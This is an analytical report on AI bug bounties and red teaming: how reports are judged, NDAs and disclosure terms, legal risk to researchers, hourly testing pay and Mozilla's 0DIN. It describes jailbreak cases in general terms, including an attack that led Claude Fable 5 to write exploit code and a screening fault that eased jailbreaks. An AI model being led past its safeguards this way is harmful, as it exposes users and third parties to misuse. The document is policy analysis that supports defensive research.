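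The panel also discovered a fault in its own system. WildGuard, a separate screening model, was supposed to stop harmful answers. The version used at the event instead prompted OLMo to try again with added instructions to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants didn't know this, and many of their reports reflected the fault. Anthropic faced a similar problem in its first classifier test and decided not to count a jailbreak that depended on a deployment fault.

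The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide their failed attempts. Spot checks found several reports whose data didn't support their arguments. Such logs protect a company from selective evidence and would also help a researcher prove that a rejected report was valid.

Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card appeared to support that use, so the panel revised it to rule out legal advice. The revision warns only people who read the card, and it doesn't change the model's answers. If a flaw means that a model fails to do what its vendor promised, the vendor can fix it by promising less, and a vendor that promises very little will have few reportable flaws. As a partial remedy, Cattell and colleagues propose bringing a use into scope once it becomes common, even if the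 vendor never listed it.

A commercial company might have judged the reports more harshly. OLMo's developers had invited the criticism, were spending at most $10,000 and had no major product launch at stake.

### Disputes on the public record

Piao and colleagues report that earlier research with bounty hunters found common frustrations with slow replies, disputes over severity and limited feedback. Most of this research concerns conventional software. It shows that bounty hunters often feel badly treated, though they aren't always right about a bug's severity.

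Companies often describe the same disagreements as a lack of evidence. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* says the company's most common reason for rejecting abuse reports is that its staff can't see why the proposed attack would be severe. Google invites researchers to reply with more detail and promises to read replies even to closed reports. This informal appeal is useful, but it goes to the same company that rejected the report.

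Piao and colleagues write that Boucher and colleagues got little response when they reported that an imperceptible change to a text could disrupt several commercial language systems. Most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

Outside bodies have also treated AI flaws inconsistently at times. Cattell and colleagues compare weaknesses that researchers found in machine-learning products from two security companies, Proofpoint and Cylance. The Proofpoint weakness received a CVE identifier, while the Cylance one received a public warning from CERT, a body that coordinates vulnerability reports, but no CVE.

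If a vendor rejects a report, a researcher who hasn't signed a non-disclosure agreement can publish it. This gives the vendor a reason to take reports seriously, but a public argument may not settle who is right.

The most disruptive recent dispute over severity arose outside a bounty program. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its newest general-access model, on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

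Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was minor, reporting that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On June 26, CNAS (2026), a US think tank, wrote that the exact severity of the jailbreak "remains contested".

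Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence, because outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat it. But Anthropic chose the comparison and had more to lose than anyone else. A company facing weeks without its newest product has a much stronger reason to rate a flaw as minor than one facing only a bounty payment.

Public cases can't show how often companies judge reports unfairly. Researchers who feel cheated have more reason to write about it than those whose reports went smoothly. Ten public complaints would also be more worrying at a company that received 100 reports than at one that received 10,000. Confidentiality rules hide an unknown number of other disputes.

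### What could make the decisions fairer

The easiest remedy is for the company to publish a success test in advance, as OpenAI does with its 50% threshold for attacks on agents. But such a rule should also state the number of attempts. An attack that works 60% of the time in the long run has a 17% chance of succeeding in fewer than half of ten attempts, and only about a 2% chance of doing so in 100 attempts. More attempts make the test fairer, and they add little work if a program can run them automatically.

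A fixed test determines whether an attack works, but not how much to pay for it. Such a test is also hard to write for bias and misleading advice. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's own teams triage the reports, and the company keeps discretion over the rewards.

An appeal to a different reviewer inside the company would catch careless mistakes, such as closing a report after three unlucky attempts to reproduce it. It would help less when both reviewers have an interest in avoiding an expensive fix. A small fee, returned if the appeal succeeds, would discourage hopeless appeals, but it would also deter researchers with little money.

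An independent panel deals with the conflict of interest more directly. Under Cattell and colleagues' proposal, a vendor would review each report first, and the researcher could appeal any rejection to the panel. The vendor could show the panel confidential data that it would not show the researcher. The panel could then check a claim that the researcher's examples were unrepresentative, and overrule the vendor if the data didn't support it.

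Such a panel would be expensive. If three experts each spent four hours on a case at $150 an hour, the case would cost $1,800. If researchers had appealed 20 of the 200 reports about OLMo, the panel would have cost $36,000, nearly five times what participants earned. Spending $1,800 to review a $50 award makes little sense, but it could be worthwhile for a $25,000 jailbreak prize, so a company might allow outside appeals only above a certain sum. It would then need a different way to handle reports of serious harm that earn little or no money. Judges who depend on the company for future work might favour it, so someone outside the company should choose them.

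Companies could publish their acceptance rates with little effort, and this would help researchers decide where to work. HackerOne advises its clients to be open about how they grade and reward AI flaws, because this builds trust. But a low rate doesn't prove that a company is unfair, since it may receive many poor reports. The number of reports a company closed without payment and then acted on would be more revealing. Companies would have to track what happened to rejected reports, and an outsider would probably need to audit the figures, since a company could avoid embarrassment by calling a later fix unrelated.

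Finally, a company could give the prize money to a third party before testing begins. This guarantees that the money exists, but it removes the financial reason to reject reports only if the company can't get back what is left. The OLMo exercise had $2,600 left over. If the company had to give any leftover money to charity, it would save nothing by rejecting a valid report. It might still reject the report to avoid bad publicity or a delayed launch, so this remedy would work best if someone other than the company decided which reports were valid.

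## What non-disclosure terms and legal risk do to participants

A researcher who thinks a company has misjudged a report can publish it, unless an agreement forbids this. OpenAI's biology bounties, which require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), have the strictest published terms. When OpenAI (2025) announced the first of them, it wrote that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA", and it repeated the sentence for the rounds on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Participants in OpenAI's continuing program also sign an NDA.

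Those four words cover nearly everything that happens in a bounty. Prompts are what the researcher types, completions are the model's answers, and findings are the researcher's conclusions. Communications presumably include OpenAI's replies, or its failure to reply. None of the announcements gives an end date for the duty of confidentiality.

### When researchers may publish

Other programs restrict researchers less, although most leave the timing to the company.

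| Program | What stays confidential | When the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Prompts, answers, findings and communications | No date given |
| OpenAI, security (2023 rules) | Details of the vulnerability | When OpenAI authorises it, typically within 90 days |
| Anthropic, security (May 2026) | The vulnerability's existence and details | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
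| Google, main bounty (February 2025) | No fixed list | After "reasonable advance notice" |
| Microsoft (November 2026) | The whole submission | An outline after the fix, full details 30 days later |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 contest | The entrant's own attacks | 30 days after the contest |

The OpenAI security terms come from BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, which reproduced the original rules. OpenAI may have changed them since. Google has the loosest wording. It promises to fix bugs "in a sensible timeframe" and asks for notice in exchange. Reports published too early usually earn nothing, but Google considers them case by case.

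Microsoft bars researchers from showing an unfixed flaw to anyone else, including the reviewers of an academic paper. Researchers who give Microsoft a deadline for the fix lose the bounty, and those who publish early may have to repay it. Permission to publish depends on a fix, so the terms set no publication date for a flaw that Microsoft can't or won't fix.

Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but its policy sets no deadline for Anthropic to give written confirmation. The policy has no publication terms for jailbreaks, which people report by email. The announcement of Anthropic's 2024 jailbreak bounty doesn't mention confidentiality, though participants may have agreed to it separately.

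Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, nine of which allowed public disclosure. The nine included OpenAI's security channel but not its form for reporting harmful content. Researchers told the team that a system's rules on disclosure and anonymity were often unclear.

### What a signatory gives up

A biologist who signs OpenAI's agreement and finds a jailbreak that passes the challenge might suspect that it would also work on a rival's model, but sending the prompt to the rival would break the agreement. Anthropic's security policy, by contrast, expressly allows researchers to report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations.

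OpenAI could itself warn the rival. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. But the biologist can't make OpenAI send a warning, and may never learn whether it did.

The biologist also can't publish the method. If OpenAI announces that its biology safeguards have worked, the biologist can't reply that they failed. If OpenAI ignores the report, the biologist can't reveal that either, because the agreement covers communications. The biologist can't show the work to an employer who hasn't signed, and OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5 round required collaborators to sign too. These restrictions follow from the one sentence OpenAI has published. The full agreement may contain exceptions, and OpenAI can always give permission.

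In the model of Gal-Or and colleagues, researchers work for reputation as well as cash, so an NDA also reduces their effort. For a bounty hunter who would gain $10,000 in reputation by publishing, an NDA reduces the total value of a $50,000 prize from $60,000 to $50,000. By the square-root formula, that person puts in about 9% less effort. For an academic who values a publication as much as the prize, effort falls by 29%. NDAs therefore most discourage people whose careers depend on publishing, who may include many of the biologists OpenAI wants.

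### Exceptions for regulators and whistleblowers

OpenAI's announcements mention no exception for telling a regulator. Whistleblower laws can sometimes override a contract, but they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and a company with a weak safeguard may not have broken any law. A participant would need a lawyer to find out whether they were protected, and the fee could easily exceed a partial award.

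Anthropic has made an explicit exception to confidentiality in a different program, Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that finds vulnerabilities in software. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic began to let partners share findings with regulators, other security teams, the maintainers of open-source software and the press. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic said that partners had originally requested the confidentiality agreements and that it had adapted them as the program matured. Partners must still allow time for a fix and avoid publishing dangerous details (Quartz, 2026).

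Glasswing concerns flaws in other people's software, so Anthropic had less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI would from reports about its own safeguards. But the change shows that a developer can write an exception for regulators while keeping the most dangerous details private.

### How much secrecy the danger justifies

The case for secrecy is strongest for jailbreaks that get a model to help with a biological weapon. The developer may need months to block one, if it can block it at all. Meanwhile, anyone who learns the method can use it, and the harm could be irreversible.

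The method may also work on other companies' models, including open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. Many attacks in Gray Swan's late 2025 contest worked on models from more than one company. The challenge questions are sensitive too, because they show which knowledge OpenAI's experts worry about most. A well-meaning researcher may also misjudge which details are safe to reveal, so a blanket rule is easier to follow than one with exceptions.

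These are good reasons to hide the method, the answers and the questions, perhaps for years, but much weaker reasons to hide whether anyone succeeded, how many people did, and how serious their findings were. Attackers already have grounds to think a search is worth their time, because OpenAI's own prize suggests that success is possible and Anthropic has published its participants' successes. This weakens the best argument for hiding the outcomes, which is that news of a success would encourage attackers to search.

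Delaying disclosure would reduce the remaining risk. Now that testing of GPT-5.5 has ended, OpenAI could state how many people took part, how many got all five answers, and how many of the methods it has since blocked. If one of those methods still worked on a current model, OpenAI could withhold that part of the count until the method stopped working.

Anthropic already publishes such numbers about vulnerabilities it finds in other people's software. Its disclosure dashboard listed 23,019 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726. For each finding that Anthropic has reported but not yet made public, the dashboard gives a hash, a string of characters calculated from a document. The hash doesn't reveal what the document contains. Once the document is public, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the document existed on the stated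 date and hasn't changed since.

A bounty participant could publish a hash of their report to prove when they reported a jailbreak, without revealing how it works. OpenAI's terms seem to rule this out, since even a hash would reveal that they had found something.

OpenAI has chosen to disclose some serious flaws itself. It announced that CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker impersonate users on websites where they had logged in. Security holes are usually easier to close for good than jailbreaks, so disclosure was easier here than it would be for a biological jailbreak. Still, OpenAI gave customers an idea of how serious the flaws were, which participants in the biology bounty are not allowed to do. Keeping the existence, number and severity of findings secret indefinitely appears to protect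 OpenAI's reputation more than it protects the public.

### Deadlines and the speed of fixes

In conventional security, researchers typically give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, according to Tech Brew. This deadline discourages delay. A vendor that controls the publication date can postpone a fix without embarrassment.

The argument about incentives is sound, but the evidence that deadlines make AI developers fix flaws faster is poor. No developer appears to have published repair times with and without a deadline. The bounty manager told Plantin and Hurel about a battle over a 90-day limit, which is evidence that staff argue about deadlines, but not that deadlines speed up fixes. Deadlines can also cause problems. Google and Microsoft quarrelled in 2015 after Google disclosed a vulnerability under its rigid 90-day policy. Mythos now finds flaws faster than human teams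 can handle them, and Tech Brew expects many more 90-day deadlines to run at once as a result.

Waiting is also risky, because someone else may find the flaw. As an illustration, if attackers had a 0.5% chance of finding it each day, the chance that they had found it would be 36% after 90 days and 84% after a year. Secrecy protects users less as time passes, unless the company uses that time to fix the flaw.

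Letting researchers disclose everything after 90 days would still be reckless for a biological jailbreak that works. A two-stage rule would be better. After 90 days, the researcher could reveal that the flaw exists, how serious it is and whether the company has fixed it, but would keep the method secret until the danger had passed. This would put some pressure on the company without giving attackers instructions. Under Microsoft's current terms, a researcher who proposed such a deadline for a fix would lose the bounty.

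Developers give themselves more freedom to disclose the flaws they find than they give bounty participants. OpenAI's policy is to report flaws it finds in other companies' software privately first, "unless the details demand otherwise". The published terms of its biology bounty don't give participants the right to make the same judgment.

### The legal position of people who sign nothing

Researchers who test a public model without an agreement keep their right to speak, but they may not have permission to test. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. A company can ban a researcher without going to court and may lose almost nothing by doing so, but the ban can end a study of bias or misleading advice that requires months of access. Even Google, in its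 bounty rules, advises researchers to create a separate account for testing because it can't guarantee that it will restore an account it disables.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers, creates a further risk. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, warns that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, the department may not count a study of whether a model treats women unfairly as security research. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so it doesn't stop a company from suing.

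The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) describes a petition by Jonathan Weiss for an exemption that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI and share their methods and results.

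Academic researchers, the Justice Department and some members of Congress called for legal protection. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for such protection, told the Copyright Office that the many signatures on a researchers' letter showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The signatures are good evidence that researchers were worried, but they don't show how many studies the law prevented.

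The office denied the exemption in October 2024, for reasons that partly helped researchers. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, found that their difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms and not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains that the office does not consider three common practices to violate the section when researchers use them alone:

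- jailbreaks and prompt injection
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests.

Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, welcomed the decision and said that companies had often used the DMCA to "clap-back at security researchers" (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*). The clarification should make that harder, but it doesn't stop a company from banning the new account as well, or from suing for breach of its terms of service. Researchers who break encryption to study something other than security may still violate section 1201.

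The law had changed little by early December 2026, but the next round of exemptions is under way. In its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the U.S. Copyright Office says it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which needs further review, so the exemption for security research should survive. Supporters of new exemptions have until December 7 to file their first comments. Researchers can't expect a new exemption before October 2027, when the next three-year period starts.

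### What safe harbors promise

A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban a researcher who tests in good faith within stated rules. Many companies promise only not to sue. Anthropic, for example, rules out legal action in its policy but doesn't promise to leave the researcher's account open. Microsoft goes further by waiving the parts of its site policies that conflict with permitted bounty research. It also treats such research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the DMCA.

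Both companies reserve the sole right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Microsoft's terms also cap the damages a participant can recover in a dispute at $100. Neither company can protect a researcher from a third party, such as a firm whose software the test affected.

It is unclear how far these promises cover jailbreaks. Anthropic's safe harbor protects people who follow its policy when looking for vulnerabilities, but that policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. Someone who emails a jailbreak to the address in the policy has followed its instructions and still can't be certain that the safe harbor applies.

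HackerOne (2026) tried to close this gap in January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it authorise tests of a model's behaviour, including attempts to bypass its safeguards. They also agree not to sue, and to support a researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorised work. Under HackerOne's guidance, a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it can't withdraw protection afterwards. These terms are better for researchers than Anthropic's or Microsoft's wording.

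HackerOne's AI safe harbor protects only researchers who test the products of companies that have adopted it. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for conventional security by default in new programs, but leaves the AI version off until the company selects it. Adopting the AI version doesn't widen a program's scope, so a researcher may gain legal protection for finding a jailbreak and still earn nothing.

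Researchers who fear retaliation could report anonymously, but of the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only those of CERT, the AI Incident Database and Anthropic's HackerOne program allowed this.

### What participants have been able to say

Some of OpenAI's early testers have spoken publicly. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed several by name in April 2023, the month after GPT-4's release. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations examined how the model might help with cyberattacks on military systems and said she had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to". She and other security testers also found that the model's answers became considerably safer during testing. Many of the testers described OpenAI's assessment as rigorous.

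Sherwood News spoke to OpenAI red teamers in 2024, including the AI researcher Nathan Labenz. Most of them also thought the company was taking safety seriously and had a sound process.

These accounts show that testers bound by confidentiality can sometimes describe a model's weaknesses in general terms after its release. They are weaker evidence that testers are satisfied, because reporters can quote only people who are willing to talk, and those with complaints have more to fear from a breach of contract or the loss of future work. OpenAI warned applicants to its Red Teaming Network that projects may stay confidential "for an indefinite period". OpenAI had also brought in the testers in these articles to examine unreleased models, so their experience may differ from that of someone competing for a prize.

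There are no comparable accounts from OpenAI's biology bounties, and because of the NDA, outsiders can't tell what their absence means. If 30 of 100 participants thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected their reports, a few would normally complain in public. Under the NDA, outsiders would probably hear nothing, just as they would if all 100 were content. The NDA also hurts OpenAI if it treats people well, because satisfied participants can't describe how it handled their findings.

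## Paid red-teaming networks and pay by time

Some AI companies choose their testers in advance and pay them by the hour or for a whole engagement. The company can then direct the testers to questions that no bounty covers.

OpenAI announced its Red Teaming Network in 2023. Gray Swan's *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* advertises private testing by people who did well in its public contests. HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)* and Bugcrowd's *AI Safety & Security Solutions* (2024) describe services from these two bounty platforms. Developers can also hire contractors through firms that supply people to train and evaluate models. Mercor, one of these firms, posted the job listing *AI Safety Red Teamer* in 2026.

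| Arrangement | How it selects testers | Who sets the task | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's network | By application, on expertise and background | OpenAI | For time, at an unpublished rate |
| Gray Swan's private testing | From top performers in its contests | Gray Swan and the client | Unpublished |
| HackerOne's AI red teaming | By skill and field, from over 1,000 researchers | HackerOne and the client | Per finding, with suggested minimums from $200 (low severity) to $3,000 (critical) |
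| Bugcrowd's bias assessments | From researchers it already trusts | Not stated | Per finding, rising with impact |
| Mercor's listing | By degree and at least five years' experience | Not stated | $70 to $84 an hour |

A company that chooses its testers in advance may still pay them by result. HackerOne's engagements last 15 or 30 days, and under its suggested rewards a tester who found nothing in that time would not be paid. Bugcrowd's bias assessments may also share a problem with Twitter's contest, which is that harm to a small group can look like a low-impact finding.

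### What became of OpenAI's network

OpenAI invited experts in 26 fields, from chemistry to child safety, to join its red-teaming network, and did not require experience with AI. Members could work as little as five hours a year. OpenAI decided who would test each model and planned to bring in new perspectives each time. This gave OpenAI a wide range of views, but members could not count on regular work or choose what to examine.

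Applications to the network closed on December 1, 2023. OpenAI said it might reopen them, but it does not appear to have announced a new round or an end to the network. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* still listed the network as part of the company's external testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions "structured red teaming efforts" but does not name the network.

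Employees now do some of the work. OpenAI advertised in 2026 for a Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist to lead biological testing and develop the company's biology bounties. It also advertised for a cybersecurity red teamer who would spend part of their time on the Safety Bug Bounty.

OpenAI offers to pay every outside organisation that assesses its models, though some decline, and the payment never depends on the results. In one project, OpenAI had biology experts try their own scenarios on a version of the model that refused nothing. The experts then rated how much the model would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which tests safeguards. A jailbreak bounty could not buy such an assessment, because finding that the model gives little help is as useful as finding that it gives a lot.

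### Contests as auditions

According to Kahn, participants in Gray Swan's private arenas sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes test models without guardrails, which the public arena never offers. Gray Swan (2025) reported hiring more than ten contractors and several full-time employees from its contestants.

Contest results probably show better than a résumé whether someone can break a model. But Gray Swan's contests have mostly rewarded speed and volume, so their results show less about whether someone can patiently measure how often a model misleads people.

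The audition can also be long and badly paid. Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* describes Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 Gray Swan challenges in almost a year. A contractor at Mercor's rates would earn that in under 150 hours. Bettridge started for fun, so the low pay matters less to him than it would to someone who needs the income.

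### Why the hourly rate can mislead

Mercor hires its red teamers as independent contractors and can end a project early, depending on "needs and performance". When Mercor closed another red-teaming position, it used the *AI Red-Teamer* posting to send applicants to a talent pool that stays open whether or not a project is running. A contractor therefore can't predict their yearly earnings from a rate of $84 an hour.

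The best figures on unpaid time cover data workers in general, who label data and rate answers as well as test models. The US trade union CWA reported a survey of 160 American data workers, with 15 longer interviews. They earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. A worker with the median wage and paid hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would average less than $12 an hour, including the waiting time.

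AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports similar accounts from workers at Outlier, a platform for AI training work, in five countries. They said most of their training and meetings were unpaid. One worker in Portugal estimated this reduced their real pay to about $4 an hour.

A trade union has an interest in showing that conditions are bad, and dissatisfied workers may be more willing to answer its survey. Experienced red teamers probably earn far more than these workers, but their actual pay can also fall below the advertised rate if their employer doesn't count preparation or waiting as work.

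### How pay by time changes the incentives

A tester on an hourly rate can afford to investigate a vague suspicion, such as that a model flatters people who sound upset. If 20 hours of conversations show no such pattern, the tester is still paid for the time and has no financial reason to hide or exaggerate the result. The client also gets a record of what the tester tried.

The weakness of hourly pay is that testers earn the same for an hour on an easy problem as for an hour on the hardest one. In Anthropic's public demonstration, the prize gave people who had passed seven of the eight questions a reason to keep going. An hourly tester might reasonably report the seven successes and move on.

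Hourly testers also depend on the client for their next contract. Someone who works 20 hours a month at $80 an hour earns $19,200 a year from that client, and may hesitate to submit a report that would delay a launch. Bounty hunters depend on the client to accept their reports, but they have no financial reason to find less.

In *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a study based on interviews with 17 people in China, two outsourced testers described pressure of this kind. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the testers should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. The other was testing a weather-prediction system when furious leaders ordered the team to stop its attacks.

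These accounts don't show that the testers feared losing a contract, and employees face pressure too. An engineer at a fashion company told Ren and colleagues about a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. A client's safety staff might also prefer to rehire the testers who find the most flaws. Testers therefore have less to fear if the person who awards the next contract isn't responsible for launching the product.

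### The same $50,000 spent in different ways

Suppose a developer has $50,000, the amount OpenAI now offers for a universal jailbreak in biology, and is worried about both universal jailbreaks and misleading medical answers. It could offer all the money as a jailbreak prize. Or it could buy 500 hours of testing at $100 an hour, with $80 going to the tester and $20 to an agency, and assign 300 hours to jailbreaks and 200 to medical answers.

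Anthropic's demonstration paid $55,000 in prizes and produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, which gives a rough success rate. The table is based on the assumptions that a $50,000 prize would attract the same amount of work, that hired testers would be as productive per hour as the demonstration's participants, and that a tester can check 12 medical conversations an hour.

| Use of the money | Hours spent on jailbreaks | Chance of finding a universal jailbreak | Medical conversations checked |
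|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 prize | 3,700 | 63% | None |
| $50,000 of hourly work | 300 | 8% | 2,400 |
| $30,000 prize and $20,000 of hourly work | 2,200 to 2,900 | 45% to 54% | 2,400 |

The prize is much better at finding the jailbreak because it attracts many hours of work that the company doesn't pay for. Hired testers would have to be about 12 times as productive per hour to match it. This is possible, since the demonstration's winners needed only 50 hours each on average, and 300 hours would be enough for six such people. But the company would have to identify them in advance.

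Hourly pay works much better for the medical question. If 3% of the model's answers were misleading, the testers would find about 72 cases, and the company could estimate that the true rate was between roughly 2.3% and 3.7%. The prize would give nobody a financial reason to collect this evidence.

If nobody found a jailbreak, the company would keep its $50,000 prize but might not know how hard people had tried. Under the hourly contract, it would have spent its whole budget and have a record of 300 hours of testing without a success. That would be fairly strong evidence that similar testers would succeed less than once in 100 hours, but not evidence against a jailbreak that takes 1,000 hours to find.

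Dividing the money looks best in this example, because the company would lose only some of its chance of finding a jailbreak and still get the whole medical study. The range for the smaller prize comes from the two formulas in the economic models, which imply that cutting the prize by 40% would reduce effort by 23% or 40%. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument suggests that the company should hire different people for the two jobs.

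### How much influence testers have

A client that pays for time usually decides what the testers look for. One participant in Ren and colleagues' study, an outside expert on a government project, received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the model repeat them. Another worked on a four-person team at a social media company, where each member monitored an assigned set of keywords. The team discussed only those keywords and had no broader goal. Hourly pay could have supported open-ended exploration in both cases, but the instructions allowed little of it.

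Testers also tend to start late. Eleven participants described red teaming that began after the software had been built, when a serious finding would be expensive to act on. The testers also had little seniority. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design or use collections of test prompts. They found that the way these practitioners thought about risk led them to overlook who was using a model and in what context. Some of the limits on testing therefore come from the testers' habits and training as well as from the client.

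The wording of red-teaming instructions can also change the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, with time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks. They then gave an AI attacker 45 versions of real instructions and ran 22,500 attacks. Very general and very specific instructions led to more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, but less often when they explicitly defined harm.

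Human testers may respond to a brief differently than an AI attacker does, so these results don't show how a client should brief them. But the results do suggest that a client needs to consider what it asked for when interpreting a low number of findings.

### Exposure to disturbing material

Red teamers may see violent or sexual material repeatedly, as content moderators do. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that red teamers also help create this material, by playing a role and drawing the model into a harmful exchange. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that research on red teamers' mental health is limited. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) studied content moderators and suggested that red teamers could face similar risks to their mental health, but it did not establish that moderation causes mental health problems.

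Most companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support. One woman said her managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained of its effects or left. The managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit.

An early Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), was more positive. The people who reviewed red-teaming conversations generally said they enjoyed the task, but they were answering a survey from the company that paid them, and reviewing a conversation is different from creating one.

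That study recommended paying for time instead of setting quotas, because quotas add to the stress of seeing harmful content. Paying per finding can have a similar effect, since a tester who stops after a disturbing exchange gives up a possible reward. Hourly pay removes this pressure only if breaks are paid. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) suggests other protections, including warnings, the right to opt out and a choice of topics. A contractor may hesitate to opt out if the client can end the project early.

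### Whom the interviews miss

Interviews can reveal pressures that don't appear in contracts or results, such as a boss's hint to go easy on the defenders, but not how common those pressures are. Ren and colleagues found participants through social networks and referrals, which tend to lead to people who know one another. More than half had less than a year's experience, and only two worked for independent red-teaming companies. Only two were women, so the account of how managers reassigned work by gender rests on very few people.

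People who signed strict confidentiality agreements, or who left because the work distressed them, are probably less likely to join such studies. Neither interview study made pay a research question. Participants' motives are also hard to separate from their circumstances, since someone who calls red teaming meaningful may still need the money. A survey that compared hourly testers with bounty hunters, and included people who had quit, would show more about how payment affects what testers report.

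## Bounties funded by third parties and governments

A developer that runs its own bounty chooses which flaws to pay for, judges the reports and often controls what the finder may publish. Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked in 2018 whether governments or charities could pay for bounties where a vendor would not, and a few organisations have since tried this. These programs are too few to tell whether externally funded bounties uncover more flaws than a developer's own, but their rules and records show which restrictions a different funder can lift.

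### Mozilla's 0DIN

Mozilla began paying for bugs in its own browser in 2004, and it now also buys flaws in other organisations' AI models through its 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN). Under terms updated on October 2, 2026, 0DIN pays up to $15,000 for flaws in widely used closed and open-weight models. It pays for ordinary jailbreaks, which most large developers' public programs do not.

In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed models from 14 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It offered $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak, though the October terms let reviewers rate a jailbreak as high severity, which can earn up to $5,000. The top reward, $15,000, was for extracting a model's parameters, which mainly harms the developer. So 0DIN, like the developers, pays less for getting past a safeguard than for the most serious security flaws.

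0DIN also excludes some easy findings. Its June price list included a $100 payment for getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions, but marked it as not applicable for every model named. 0DIN also accepted no drug-related jailbreaks of the listed Anthropic models. Such findings are probably too common to be worth buying. These exclusions support the developers' case for excluding ordinary jailbreaks, because 0DIN has much less reason than the developers to make the models look safe.

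It treats duplicate reports more generously than the usual rule of paying only the first finder. For a low-severity flaw, the first reporter gets the full reward, the second gets half and the third gets a fifth. If the reward is $500 and three people are equally likely to finish first, second or third, each would get $283 on average, compared with $167 if only the first were paid. For more serious flaws, people who report within seven days of the first submission share the reward, and a better report earns extra. This weakens the incentive to rush out a poor report, at least within that week.

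Researchers can also send 0DIN a short summary of a finding before they submit the full details. Within three business days, 0DIN tells them whether the flaw is in scope and gives a likely price range. This protects researchers, because submitting the full details gives Mozilla permission to use them, whether or not it pays.

0DIN tries to contact the affected developer only after it has agreed a contract with the researcher. The developer can then ask for the full report. If the flaw is in an application built on a model, the developer has up to 120 days to fix it before 0DIN publishes the details. There is no deadline for a flaw in the model itself. 0DIN publishes once it decides, at its sole discretion, that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models, and a researcher under contract must keep the details secret until then. If a jailbreak keeps working for years, that researcher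 may have to keep it secret for about as long as someone who signed a developer's NDA.

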